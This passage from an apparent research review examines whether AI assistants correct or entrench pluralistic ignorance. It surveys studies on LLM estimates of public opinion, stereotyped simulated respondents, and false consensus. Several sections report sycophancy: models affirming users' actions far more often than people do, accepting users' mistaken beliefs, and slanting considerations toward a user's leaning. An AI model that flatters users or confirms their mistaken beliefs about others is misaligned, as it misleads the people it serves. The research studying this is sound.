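The second equation shows how silence can undo a private correction. Suppose a member of the team moderately dislikes the evening rule (y = 0.5) and learns from an assistant that the group leans against it (ỹ = 0.3). If she faces a large penalty for speaking (c = 1), objecting scores −1 + 0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2, so she stays silent. If the other opponents do the same, only the rule's supporters speak and x̄ is −1. With α₂ = 0.1, β₂ = 0.3 and no material benefit, her estimate of the group's attitude falls to −0.07 after one round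 and −0.29 after two, even if her own attitude doesn't change. These values are only illustrative.

If speaking had little downside (c = 0.2), she would object at once, and the private message would have been enough. Ana's private message did not work because she cared about how many colleagues would object with her. People in this model care about what others privately think, so they need no assurance that anyone else will act. Whether private information is enough therefore depends on what people fear. Learning that colleagues secretly agree reassures someone who fears their disapproval, but is much less reassuring to someone who fears being the only one to complain to the manager.

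Gavrilets and colleagues model a tight culture as one where people strongly want to fit in and have little drive to act on their own attitudes. They also learn less from what others express, since they know it may be insincere. In simulations of 10,000 people, pluralistic ignorance in loose cultures rises quickly to a high peak and then fades, because attitudes change faster than beliefs about others. In tight cultures, it peaks lower but lasts longer. It eventually disappears in both kinds of culture if everyone observes the whole population, but it can persist locally if people see only their own contacts.

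Gavrilets and colleagues therefore recommend different remedies for loose and tight cultures. In loose cultures, they advise publicising the benefits of the change, which shifts attitudes, and using accurate polls or pledges by peers, which help people see that others' attitudes have changed. In tight cultures, they advise making it safer to speak, through anonymity or legal protection. Once a visible minority has formed, others can follow it, much as Granovetter's rioters do.

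This advice comes from theory alone. Gavrilets and colleagues chose simple formulas to link tightness to the model's other quantities and did not estimate them from data. The model is also hard to refute with a single survey. Geiger and colleagues found that people in looser countries misjudged climate opinion more, which fits the model if error in those countries was near its peak. The opposite finding could also have fit, if error had already peaked in loose countries while the slower-changing error in tight ones remained. And because everyone in the model sees the same x̄, it can't be used to compare a private message with a public one.

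### Private chats and shared answers

None of these studies involved an AI assistant, so applying them to assistants is an inference. A user who asks an assistant what colleagues or compatriots think is in much the same position as a household with Arias's CD: they get the answer privately, with no sign that anyone else has received it. The Mexican and Kyrgyz results both suggest that such an answer could leave people's behavior unchanged, whether or not it corrects their beliefs. The Riyadh results are a partial exception. Some husbands acted on a chart that each saw on his own phone, but they were sitting in one room and may have assumed that the other men saw it too.

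A person can privately ask an assistant whether others share their unpopular view without revealing it to anyone who might punish them. This advantage of privacy matters most in tight cultures, but it doesn't make expressing the view to other people any safer.

Widespread use could make assistants' answers work more like public announcements. If Ana knows that her colleagues all consult the same assistant and that it gives them all the same figure, she can infer that Ben has seen it, and that Ben can infer the same about her. The closest evidence comes from the Kyrgyz women. When an interviewer told them that many of their neighbours had heard the same estimate, this clearly changed what they thought their neighbours believed. Users of an assistant, however, would have to infer for themselves that others had seen the same figure.

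Ana needs 40 of the other 69 opponents, or 58 per cent, to object. She must therefore believe that at least this many have asked the assistant about the rule, received the same answer and believed it. She must also believe that they expect enough others to have done the same. Even if she knows that everyone uses the same assistant, most of them may never have asked about the rule. If she suspects that the assistant tells each user what that user wants to hear, she cannot infer what it told Ben. An assistant could make the inference easier by mentioning that the whole staff received the survey results, if that is true.

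Easy access to private answers may also lead people to ask one another less. When India withdrew its largest banknotes in 2016, Banerjee, Breza and colleagues varied how many villagers received information about the policy, and whether everyone knew who had received it. Informing as many people as possible from the start was not always best, because people choose whether to seek information. The experiment concerned facts about banknotes, but when two people discuss a workplace rule, each also learns that the other knows it, which they can't learn from a private answer.

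A mistaken answer would also have more influence if it were shared. If everyone knows that the same assistant has told them all that few people oppose the rule, Ana has more reason to stay silent than if she had only guessed it. In Kyrgyzstan, it was the discouraging estimate that had more effect when women knew their neighbours had heard it. If the same is true of assistants, becoming a common source of information about opinion could make their underestimates more harmful without making their accurate corrections much more useful.

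## How accurately assistants estimate what a population thinks

Participants in the correction experiments received figures that researchers had measured. An assistant can correct misperceptions in the same way only if its estimates of what people think are accurate, which the fourth premise of the hopeful case assumes and the rival case denies. Almost all the evidence on this comes from studies without users, in which researchers put survey questions to a model and compare its output with real people's answers.

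An assistant could estimate a population's views by several methods, and a model that does well with one may do badly with another. The table shows each method applied to the team of ten and its evening rule.

| Task | What the assistant has to produce | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up a poll | The result of an anonymous staff survey | 70% opposed |
| Estimating a distribution directly | The share of the team opposed, without a survey | 70% opposed |
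| Simulating respondents | An answer on behalf of each member in turn, from a description of that person | Seven answers against, three for |
| Predicting second-order beliefs | The share that the average member thinks is opposed | 34% opposed |

A model that always produced 34 per cent would accurately reflect what the team believes about itself, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know what the team actually thinks.

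### How silence gets into a model

Language models learn from text, and people who keep quiet about their views don't add to it. Suppose 60 of 100 people hold view A and post half as often as the other 40. If the 40 write one post each, the 60 write 30 in total. View A then makes up 30 of 70 posts, about 43 per cent, and a reader who counted each post as one person would mistake the majority for a minority.

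In general,

share of posts = ps / (ps + 1 − s),

where s is the share of people who hold the view and p is how often they post compared with everyone else. The majority loses its lead once p falls below (1 − s) / s. For a majority of 60 per cent, this happens when its members post less than two thirds as often as the others. For a majority of 90 per cent, it happens only when they post less than a ninth as often. Ordinary reticence can therefore disguise a modest majority, but a very large one would have to go almost completely quiet.

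Unlike the pull towards a prior, unequal posting always makes the quieter side look smaller than it is. If the 40 were the ones who posted half as often as the rest, their view would make up only 25 per cent of the posts.

A model need not reproduce the 43 per cent. Its training text also contains newspaper reports of polls, and one report of a good survey is better evidence of how many people hold view A than thousands of posts. People also post less because they lack time or interest, not only because of fear, so an imbalance like the one in r/politics need not come from feeling outnumbered.

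To measure how much people's silence distorts a model's estimates, researchers would need topics on which they know both the true distribution of opinion and the balance of posts. They could then check whether the model's estimate is closer to 60 or to 43. None of the studies below made this comparison, so the mechanism is plausible but unproven.

### Looking up a poll

Surveys reach people who never post online, so an assistant that finds a good one before answering can avoid overrepresenting the views of people who do. Searching also picks up changes in opinion since the model's training ended.

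A survey can correct only some of the errors in an assistant's estimate. Any bias in what people told the interviewer remains. The assistant also has to choose a poll with the right question and the right population. Nobody has polled most offices, congregations or streets, so the assistant often can't find a survey of the people whose opinion matters most to the user.

Bruns (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Accurately Report Pre-Election Opinion Polling Patterns?*, summarises a conference talk by Jana Peters, who tested whether ChatGPT reports polls correctly. Every day from 29 January to 23 February 2025, during the German election campaign, she asked new ChatGPT sessions on two devices for the main parties' expected results according to several polling institutes, and for an average. The answers were broadly accurate, but on some days they differed significantly from the real polls for the Christian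 Democrats, the Left Party and the far-right AfD. The two sessions also did not always agree.

Election polls are about the easiest case because pollsters publish new ones every few days and the question hardly changes. Even so, two people asking on the same day could have received different figures. Bruns does not report the size of the errors or the version of ChatGPT, though it must have been available in early 2025. Newer versions may make fewer mistakes.

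### Estimating a distribution directly

Without a survey, a model has to estimate percentages from its training. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026) examined nine model versions available in 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Another team had queried these models almost daily during that year's American presidential campaign, asking them to predict what percentage of voters would tell an exit poll that they had a favourable opinion of Kamala Harris or Donald Trump.

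All nine models overestimated Harris's favourability on average, compared with five national polls. The typical estimate was about 60 per cent favourable, 10 to 15 points above the average poll, and GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o gave estimates well above 80. Errors about Trump were smaller, and their direction depended on which poll was the benchmark. The models that could search the web were not consistently closer to the polls.

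This shows that web access alone is not enough, but searching could still help. The models dated from 2024, used a search tool that researchers had attached, and were prompted for a forecast rather than the latest poll. The forecast also concerned people who would vote in November, while the polls covered adults, registered voters or likely voters, in some cases months earlier. These differences could explain an error of a few points but are unlikely to explain one of 30 points.

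Parikh and colleagues suggest two explanations, neither of which they tested. The training text may have over-represented certain media and online communities, which would fit the argument about unequal posting. Harris also became a candidate late, so the models had less text about her candidacy to learn from.

Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) ran a broader test in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*. They took 84 political questions from a 2022 survey of about 60,000 American adults and divided the respondents into 20 groups by ideology, race and gender. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small model trained on text up to October 2023. For each group and question, they either asked the model directly for the percentage choosing each answer or had it answer 20 times as a member of the group.

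The direct estimate came closer than simulation to the real distribution in 77 per cent of the 1,680 cases. Simulation did worse mainly because the imaginary members were too similar, and often all 20 gave the same answer. This similarity helped when the real group was almost unanimous. Direct estimates tended to spread opinion a little too widely, so an assistant that relies on them may understate a very large majority, much as an unsure person does.

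Direct estimates still missed a group's average answer by about 15 per cent of the response scale, and were least accurate for conservative groups.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and two open-weight models from the Llama 3 family. They used ten questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. For about 100 people per question, they gave the model a profile and asked for the probability of each possible answer. They pooled these probabilities and compared them with the survey results. This method lies between direct estimation and simulation because the model considers one person at a time but gives probabilities for that person's answers.

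Chen and colleagues measured the mismatch with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. It ranged from 0.011 to 0.023, which they treat as essentially matching the human distribution. That description is generous, because if people were evenly divided on a yes-or-no question, a divergence of 0.011 would correspond to an error of about 12 percentage points, and 0.023 to about 18.

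Even an inexact estimate from an assistant can correct a misperception if it is closer to the truth than the user's. An error of 12 points would have been about half the average guess's error in Riyadh or in the worldwide climate survey, but smaller than the average guess's error in only some countries of the eleven-country climate experiment. These figures come from different questions, so the comparison is rough.

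Some of the models' accuracy may also come from remembering published results. The survey that Gong and colleagues used was public before GPT-4o-mini's training text ended, and some of the General Social Survey results were years old. A remembered poll is as useful to a user as an estimate, but memory can only help with questions that pollsters have already asked. Researchers can rule out memory by using polls newer than the models. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) does this with 250 questions that pollsters in nine countries asked in October and early November 2026, after developers had trained all sixteen models in the test.

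### Written percentages and internal probabilities

A model's estimate can also depend on how a researcher gets it. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word before producing one, so a researcher can tell it to answer a multiple-choice question as a typical Mongolian and read off its probabilities for options A, B, C and D. Or the researcher can ask the model to write out the percentage of Mongolians who would choose each option.

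*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared the written percentages and internal probabilities of three open models, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-70B and OLMo-3.1-32B, on questions from the World Values Survey. When the prompt named a country, the two methods disagreed about the most common answer on 37 per cent of questions. The written percentages were closer to real opinion overall, scoring between 0.84 and 0.88 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The internal probabilities scored between 0.77 and 0.80.

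Liu and colleagues call the written percentages the model's knowledge and the internal probabilities its behaviour, but the two methods were about equally good at identifying the most common human answer. The written percentages scored better because their spread was closer to that of real opinion, whereas the internal probabilities were concentrated on one or two options.

A model can score well by spreading its guess across the options, even without any knowledge of the population. When the prompt named no country, Mongolia was the second-closest match to OLMo's percentages among 66 countries and regions, though the model had been trained on virtually no Mongolian text. The match was close because OLMo's percentages were almost even across the options, and Mongolians' answers happened to be too.

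Liu and colleagues also tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on three other sets of questions about particular groups and countries. On average, 29 per cent of people would have to be moved to a different answer to turn the percentages the models wrote into the real distribution. Two of the three sets consisted of questions on which groups often disagree, so the task was harder than estimating opinion on a typical subject.

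Because the two methods give different results, a question's phrasing could change which view an assistant presents as the majority's. An assistant may give one view when asked how a typical German would answer, but report that a different view is more common when asked for percentages. The 37 per cent figure comes from open models answering in a fixed format, so it shows that the problem exists but does not measure how often it arises in ordinary conversation.

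### Simulating respondents one by one

Most research on models and opinion is about simulating survey respondents, because companies and pollsters hope to replace some of them with models. It is also relevant to assistants, since a user may ask how conservative colleagues or religious relatives would react to something. Models tend to exaggerate how much a person's politics determines their other opinions.

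Chen and colleagues measured this exaggeration by calculating how much of the variation in answers political views explain. For attitudes to gender roles, political views explained about 10 per cent of the variation among real Americans but 60 to 69 per cent among simulated ones. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5 per cent and up to 67 per cent.

These percentages are easier to understand as gaps between camps. For two equally large camps and a yes-or-no question, the share of variation explained is the square of the gap between the camps' shares of yes answers.

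| Share of variation explained by camp | Support in one camp | Support in the other | Support overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 34% | 50% |
| 64% | 90% | 10% | 50% |

A model could therefore be right about the country as a whole and badly wrong about both camps. This matters for pluralistic ignorance because a person's reference group often belongs largely to one camp. In the first row, a third of one camp holds the other camp's usual view. If someone in that third consulted an assistant whose estimates matched the second row, they would hear that only one in ten people in their camp agreed with them, and would have more reason to keep quiet.

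Newer models still have this problem. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) reports similar tests of Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and GPT-6.1-Sol, a closed OpenAI model queried in October 2026. Across three American surveys, party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much variation among simulated people as among real ones. Opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and health care for veterans, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated among the simulated people.

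GPT-6.1-Sol was the most extreme on every measure, but Bang and colleagues tested it on only one of the surveys, a set of 14 questions answered by 622 online workers. They also ran it with little reasoning and had it answer all of a person's questions at once, which may have made the answers more consistent with each other. The result is a good reason not to assume that better models stereotype less, but it does not show that they stereotype more.

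Simple remedies mostly make simulated people's answers more random. Telling Qwen that real people often hold mixed views weakened the correlations, but largely for this reason. With this and similar remedies, simulated people switched sides on 15 to 18 per cent of questions when asked twice, compared with 8 per cent for real people asked ten days apart. Bang and colleagues had more success when they gave each simulated person lasting disagreements with their party on particular issues. However, their method also adjusts the results to match real polls, so it needs some of the information a user would be asking the assistant for.

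The profiles may contribute to the exaggeration. Both teams described each person with a few facts that included party or political views, and a model that knows little else about someone may rely heavily on those facts. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, found the same reliance on party in 18 models, from very small ones to the large commercial models available by January 2026. The models did worse on less common groups, such as Black Republicans. Changing the order of the facts in a profile could shift the estimate of overall support by ten points or more.

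The direction of the errors also varies between models. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (Huang and Lee, 2026), GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash predicted whether each of 340 Americans thought vaccines were safe. Gemini's average prediction was nearly right, but the other two models erred in opposite directions.

| Vaccines are safe | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
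|---|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | 70% | 26% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61% | 5% | 34% |

This counts against a simple version of the argument about silence. If public text led every model to overestimate support for the louder side, models trained on broadly similar text should err in the same direction. The argument could still hold if developers select text differently or if later training changes the balance, and two vaccine questions are a small test. But a researcher who finds that one model overestimates the size of a vocal minority cannot assume that another will.

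All three models were less accurate for Republicans than for Democrats. They also almost never predicted the neutral answer, which a quarter of real respondents chose, so a user who relied on such a simulation would think nearly everyone had taken a side.

### Predicting what people believe about others

A model could estimate opinion accurately but fail to predict how people misjudge it, or the reverse. Powdthavee and Geiger tested whether models can predict these misjudgements, using the worldwide climate survey, in which 69 per cent of people were willing to contribute but the average guess of that share was 43 per cent. They asked four models to predict the average guess in each of 125 countries, first from the country's name alone and then with further information. The table shows how far the predictions were from the actual average guesses, in percentage points.

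| Average error | Country name only | With the true share willing to contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0 | 14.9 |

Learning what people really thought helped Claude and Llama predict what people believed about one another, but it made GPT's and Gemini's predictions worse. Those two gave the true share too much weight, so their predictions of people's guesses stayed too close to it. With all the available information, their predictions implied a perception gap of about 15 points, roughly half the real gap of 28.7 points in the average country. Claude's predictions implied a gap of 27.3 points.

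An assistant that makes the GPT or Gemini mistake would overestimate how well informed people are about one another. Even when given an accurate poll, it might not identify any misperception worth correcting.

The best results are less impressive when compared with a simple regression that used the same country information. On countries left out of its training data, the regression had an average error of 4.8 points, compared with 4.6 for Claude on the same countries. The regression had an advantage because it was fitted to real guesses from other countries, while the models were given none. All four models were less accurate in poorer countries and in countries where fewer people use the internet. This is consistent with models being least accurate about people who write little online, although poorer countries differ in many other ways.

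Powdthavee and Geiger queried the models between November 2025 and January 2026, and newer models may do better. The survey was already public, so its results could have been in the models' training data. They instructed the models not to rely on memorised statistics, and found that changing the stated willingness altered most models' predictions, while swapping the country names made little difference. The predictions are therefore unlikely to be pure recall, but the published results may still have influenced them.

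The study also leaves out a comparison directly relevant to whether assistants entrench pluralistic ignorance. Researchers could ask the same model what share of people in a country would contribute and what share people there believe would. Answers near 69 and 43 per cent would show that the model had the information needed to correct the misperception, whereas answers near 43 per cent to both questions would present the misperception as the public's actual view.

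### Signs of human-like misjudgement

Models may show something like the false consensus effect. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) asked 35 models, from small open ones to GPT-5, whether they agreed with each of 4,407 everyday statements and whether most other people would. The two answers differed only about 10 per cent of the time. In one of these cases, Claude 3 Opus disagreed that 80 per cent of success is showing up but correctly predicted that most people would agree.

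A model that predicts the majority will share its own answer is correct whenever the majority does, which is often the case on everyday statements. But a rough calculation suggests that the models were also projecting their own answers onto other people. On average, their own answers matched the human majority on about 72 per cent of statements, and their predictions of what most people would think were right equally often. The typical model's own answer therefore differed from the majority's on roughly 28 statements in 100. Since its own answer and its prediction differed on only 10 in 100, it could have predicted the majority correctly on at most 10 of those 28.

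The same research compared models with 2,046 people, who answered the same two questions about a sample of the statements. Twenty-five of the 35 models scored below the median person on a measure that combined agreeing with the majority and correctly predicting its view. Many of these models are now old, and the statements were matters of common sense, not opinions that people might hide. The result suggests a tendency towards projection but does not show how strong it is in current assistants or on sensitive subjects.

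The closest imitation of pluralistic ignorance comes from simulated groups. YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, built groups of 20 agents, each a copy of a language model playing a named person. Sixteen were told to privately oppose a rule, such as a neighbourhood ban on petrol-powered leaf blowers, and four were told to support it. The agents then discussed the rule as a group. Across eight models and 100 such scenarios, between 64 and 94 per cent of the private opponents conformed in public, meaning they made supportive or neutral statements.

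After the discussion, YS asked the opponents privately what percentage of the group opposed the rule. The correct answer was 80 per cent. The average estimate was 66 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, 49 per cent for GPT-4o and 42 per cent for Kimi-K2.7, the newest of the three. The agents had in effect read a small body of public text in which most opponents hid their views, and they did not adjust their estimates enough for this hidden opposition.

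The experiment's instructions may have produced part of this error. The standard prompt told opponents that other people appeared to support the rule, and asked them to share their thoughts while fitting in. Their low estimates could simply repeat that hint. When YS removed both instructions, 52 to 92 per cent of opponents still conformed. This shows that the agents could conform without being prompted to, but not that they would misjudge the group without the hint. Asking for the same estimate before the discussion would have helped separate the effect of the hint from that of what the agents read.

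YS also tested whether having one participant speak up would end the silence. When this participant reported that several people had privately shared their concerns, public opposition rose sharply in 64 per cent of the GPT-4o groups, compared with 25 per cent when the participant cited an anonymous poll showing 80 per cent opposition. Neither message had this effect among groups of Kimi agents in any scenario. The GPT-4o result resembles that of the Singapore experiment with polls and commenters, but agents playing assigned roles face none of the social risks that people do.

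The simulated discussions resemble a task that users might well give a real assistant. Someone on the team of ten could ask it to read the team's message channel and sum up what colleagues think of the evening rule. Two of the rule's supporters write most of the messages, and no national poll would show that seven of the ten disagree with it. To answer well, the assistant would have to treat the messages as the views only of those who chose to write.

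## What users infer about others from an assistant's answers

An accurate estimate of what others believe can correct a user's misperception only if the assistant conveys it and the user both believes it and applies it to the right people. These two conditions are the last two premises of the hopeful case.

In February 2026, 49 per cent of American adults used AI chatbots and 24 per cent used them at least daily, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a survey of 5,119 people. Sixty per cent read the AI summaries above search results. Thirteen per cent got news from chatbots, and 10 per cent used them for emotional support or advice. Someone seeking such advice might ask whether it is odd to resent evening messages. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) report in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that ChatGPT alone had reached a billion weekly users worldwide by 2026.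 None of these figures measures how often people ask an assistant what others think.

Assistants are still far from being a shared source of information. Ana, who works at a company of 100 people, needs at least 40 of the other 69 opponents to object with her. If her company resembled the country, only about 34 of those 69 would use a chatbot at all.

### Explicit, implied and missing majorities

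If a member of the team of ten asks an assistant about resenting the evening rule, the assistant might say outright that most office workers dislike being messaged at night. The user can then ask for the source of this claim, or object that it describes office workers in general, not their nine teammates.

More often, perhaps, a reply only implies something about other people. It might call the resentment "a common concern", describe the rule as "controversial", or go straight to advice on raising the matter with the manager, which implies that anyone would want to. The user has to guess how many people the reply refers to, and which people. "Common" could mean a fifth of people or most of them, and "controversial" suggests an even split. A user who reads "controversial" and raises their guess from four of the ten opposing the rule to five has moved closer to the true figure of seven, but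 only by luck. The word would have misled them if only one person opposed the rule.

The assistant may also decline to guess what others believe, or say only that people's views differ. Such a reply usually leaves the user's guess unchanged, although the assistant may have no better answer.

Users can misread an assistant's position even when it is stated directly. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) found a noticeable gap between the stance an AI took and the stance participants thought it had taken. Users may be at least as likely to misread a reply that only hints at what most people believe.

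### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have randomly varied what an assistant tells users about majority opinion and then measured what those users think others believe or how willing they are to speak. The evidence on both premises therefore comes from studies of related questions.

*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing what users infer about others from an assistant's answers. In one of its five studies, 500 American Democrats and Republicans estimated how a typical member of the other party would answer six questions about environmentally friendly consumption. They then spent ten minutes asking a chatbot playing such a member about environmental policy, and estimated again. Because the chatbot represented a typical member of the other party, any opinion it gave implied that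 most of that party shared it.

The second estimates were more accurate by 0.39 points on a five-point scale. Democrats improved most. They had first believed that the average Republican opposed green products, when the average Republican moderately supported them. The chatbots exaggerated the difference between the parties. The one playing a Republican scored 3.1, while real Republicans averaged 3.7, and the one playing a Democrat scored 4.6, while real Democrats averaged 4.1. Lira Luttges and colleagues conclude that an inaccurate guide can still help if it is more accurate than the learner.

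That explanation fits the Democrats better than the Republicans. The Republicans' average estimate of Democrats was wrong by only 0.24 standard deviations, and the chatbot was wrong by 0.56, yet the Republicans also became more accurate. Individual Republicans may have been further from the truth than their average was, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The chatbots may also have sounded more moderate in conversation than in the researchers' scoring, which used their internal probabilities. But some of the improvement may have had nothing to do with the chatbot, because the study had no comparison group of people who didn't talk to one.

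Another of their studies had a comparison group and measured behaviour. The researchers randomly assigned 1,069 partisans to chat for five minutes with a chatbot that either played a political opponent discussing immigration or debated cats and dogs. Participants then chose whether to spend three minutes talking with a real opponent or reflecting on their own death. Sixty-seven per cent of those who had chatted with the simulated opponent chose the conversation, compared with 61 per cent of the others.

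So talking to an AI can make some people more willing to talk to other people. It may not make them more willing to voice an opinion that they think their own side rejects, which is the situation in pluralistic ignorance. The effect also may not last. In a further study of 1,104 Democrats, a similar chat made participants feel much warmer towards Republicans, but most of the increase had disappeared a week later.

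A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could have an assistant tell some users the true share of people who agree with them, tell others that theirs is "a common concern", and give a third group advice that does not mention other people. All three groups would then guess the share and decide whether to say something in public. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) used a measure that would suit this test. Participants wrote a social media post before and after talking to an AI, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to share it publicly.

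### Guesses about other participants

Conlon and Schwardmann measured second-order beliefs after conversations with an assistant, although their main subject was how people make decisions. In March 2026 they gave 1,510 Americans ten tasks each from a set of 30. The tasks included sharing money with a stranger, contributing to a common fund and rating a policy that would raise both incomes and prices.

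Participants first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide immediately, to chat for about three minutes with an ordinary assistant built on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, or to chat with a version instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. After deciding, participants guessed what percentage of participants had chosen above a certain threshold, such as giving away more than $1.50. The researchers picked one of each person's guesses and paid 25 cents if it was within five percentage points of the actual figure.

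Participants showed the false consensus effect. Those who leaned towards a high choice expected more people to choose high than those who leaned low did. The table shows the gap between the two groups in standard deviations, adjusted for differences between people and tasks.

| Gap between people leaning in opposite directions | No chat | Ordinary assistant | More sycophantic assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
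| In their own choices | 1.09 | 0.89 | 1.07 |
| In their guesses about others' choices | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

Chatting with the ordinary assistant narrowed the gap in guesses by 0.11 standard deviations, or about a fifth. Without the adjustment, it narrowed by 0.07, which could be due to chance. The more sycophantic assistant made almost no difference.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that participants treated the ordinary assistant as informative about what others would choose. But people also judge others partly by themselves, and the chat had changed participants' own choices. The gap in choices shrank by 19 per cent and the gap in guesses about others' choices by 20 per cent. If participants had kept assuming that others were like them, their guesses would have moved with their choices even if they had learned nothing about others from the assistant.

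Guesses can also converge without becoming more accurate. In the team of ten, the seven opponents of the evening rule guess that four people oppose it, and the three supporters guess two. If a chat led them all to guess three, the gap between the camps would vanish, but the average guess would fall from 3.4 to 3, further from the true figure of seven. The researchers know what their participants chose, so they could use the same data to check whether the guesses became more accurate.

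The result still counts against a simple version of the rival case, in which any flattering assistant leaves users more convinced that others agree with them. The ordinary assistant was sycophantic, since 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 per cent predicted that chatting with it would widen the gap in choices.

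Conlon and Schwardmann sent the experiment's opening messages to 102 other models, including those behind the leading consumer products of September 2026. All gave more supporting than opposing considerations on average, but about three quarters were less sycophantic than the assistant in the experiment. Sycophancy has shown no clear trend across models since 2024.

However, the tasks were very different from the situations in which people hide their opinions. The other participants were strangers who would never learn anyone's guesses, and few people's reputations depend on their views about how much to save or invest.

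### How approval could make a rare view feel common

Sycophancy looks more harmful when people ask about conflicts in their own lives. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did.

In an earlier version, released in 2025, Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured this by comparing the models' replies to 3,027 requests for advice with those from newspaper columnists and popular Reddit comments. The columnists and commenters approved of what the user had done in 39 per cent of cases, and this version reports a rate 47 per cent higher for the models. The models therefore approved about 57 per cent of the time if the increase is relative, or about 86 per cent if it is in percentage points.

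The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit community where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had voted against the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases on average.

In these disputes the majority's verdict is known, and the assistant contradicted it about half the time. When the assistant tells users they did nothing wrong, it makes no claim about how many people would agree, but users may infer that others would. They may count its answer as one more opinion in their favor, or as a summary of what the many people whose writing it learned from think. Its approval may also make them more confident that they are right, and so more likely to assume that others agree.

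Third, an assistant may leave out other people's objections. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in a dispute or that person's point of view. A user who sees no objections may conclude that few people object.

There is good evidence that approval makes people surer of themselves. In one experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their past with an assistant. Those who had a sycophantic assistant rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who had a non-sycophantic one, and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. Because the experiment compared two assistants, it doesn't show how either group would have differed from people who talked to nobody. The researchers also asked about trust and whether participants would use the assistant again, but the published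 outcomes don't include participants' estimates of how many people would take their side.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports that short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people more inclined to think they were better than average in traits such as intelligence and empathy. This is closer to a belief about others, but someone who feels unusually perceptive might expect their views to be in the minority, so the effect could reduce false consensus as easily as increase it.

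Conlon and Schwardmann's table contains the closest thing to a measurement of the missing step. The gap in guesses about others was almost exactly the same after a chat with their more sycophantic assistant as it was without a chat. Given the uncertainty around that estimate, an increase of more than about 0.07 standard deviations is unlikely. Sycophancy seems to have cancelled the narrowing that an ordinary assistant produced, without adding to false consensus. The result might be different in a personal quarrel, where the user badly wants an ally.

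### Agreeing with the user's guess about others

A sycophantic assistant may correct a misperception by accident when it agrees with a user's opinion, but it can also agree with the user's belief about other people. If a team member writes that she hates the evening rule but that everyone else is fine with it, the assistant might sympathise with her for being the only one, and so confirm her mistaken belief.

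Assistants tend to accept what users tell them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research in which models from seven families agreed with users' wrong beliefs 64 per cent of the time on average when users simply stated them. Those beliefs were not about public opinion, but nothing suggests that models would be less likely to accept a mistaken claim about what a user's colleagues think than a mistaken factual claim.

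In one conversation that Conlon and Schwardmann publish, a participant deciding how much to put into a fund shared with two strangers remarked that people had not been very generous in the past. The more sycophantic assistant replied that this experience was "a valuable guide", although it had no information about the two strangers. The participant contributed nothing. A single conversation can't show that the reply caused the decision, especially as the participant was already leaning that way.

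Models appear to project their own answers onto other people, which could add to the problem. *People will agree what I think* (Choi, Hong and Kim, 2024) also found a false consensus effect in popular language models of the time. If an assistant adopts the user's opinion to be agreeable, and then assumes that most people share it, it will overstate how many people agree with the user. This is plausible, but these studies did not test the whole chain.

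### Different majorities for different users

An assistant that slants its answers towards its users' views might tell a conservative that most people hold the conservative view on an issue and tell a liberal that most hold the liberal one. None of the studies described here tested this. Researchers could test it without human participants by asking a model for the same national percentage many times and changing only what the user says about their politics. Any consistent difference in its answers would be an error, because the true percentage is the same each time.

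The test would have to specify that population. If both users ask what "people like me" think, the assistant should give them different answers, and both could be accurate.

Conlon and Schwardmann's data give some reason to expect that an assistant will tell users with different leanings different things about other people. They sent the assistant 60 standard opening messages, two for each task, which differed mainly in the user's leaning. The assistant's first reply was 23 percentage points more likely to include a consideration when it favoured the side the user leaned towards. Some considerations were about other people, such as the argument against contributing to the shared fund because others might not contribute much. If the assistant followed its general pattern there, it would have raised this doubt about others more often with reluctant users than with generous ones.

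### Whether users discount what they hear

A user who knows that an assistant likes to reassure people can allow for it. Suppose someone on the team thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that most colleagues share her view, and the assistant calls the view common. How much she should learn from this depends on how often the assistant would have said it anyway:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the remark if the view is common / chance of the remark if it is rare).

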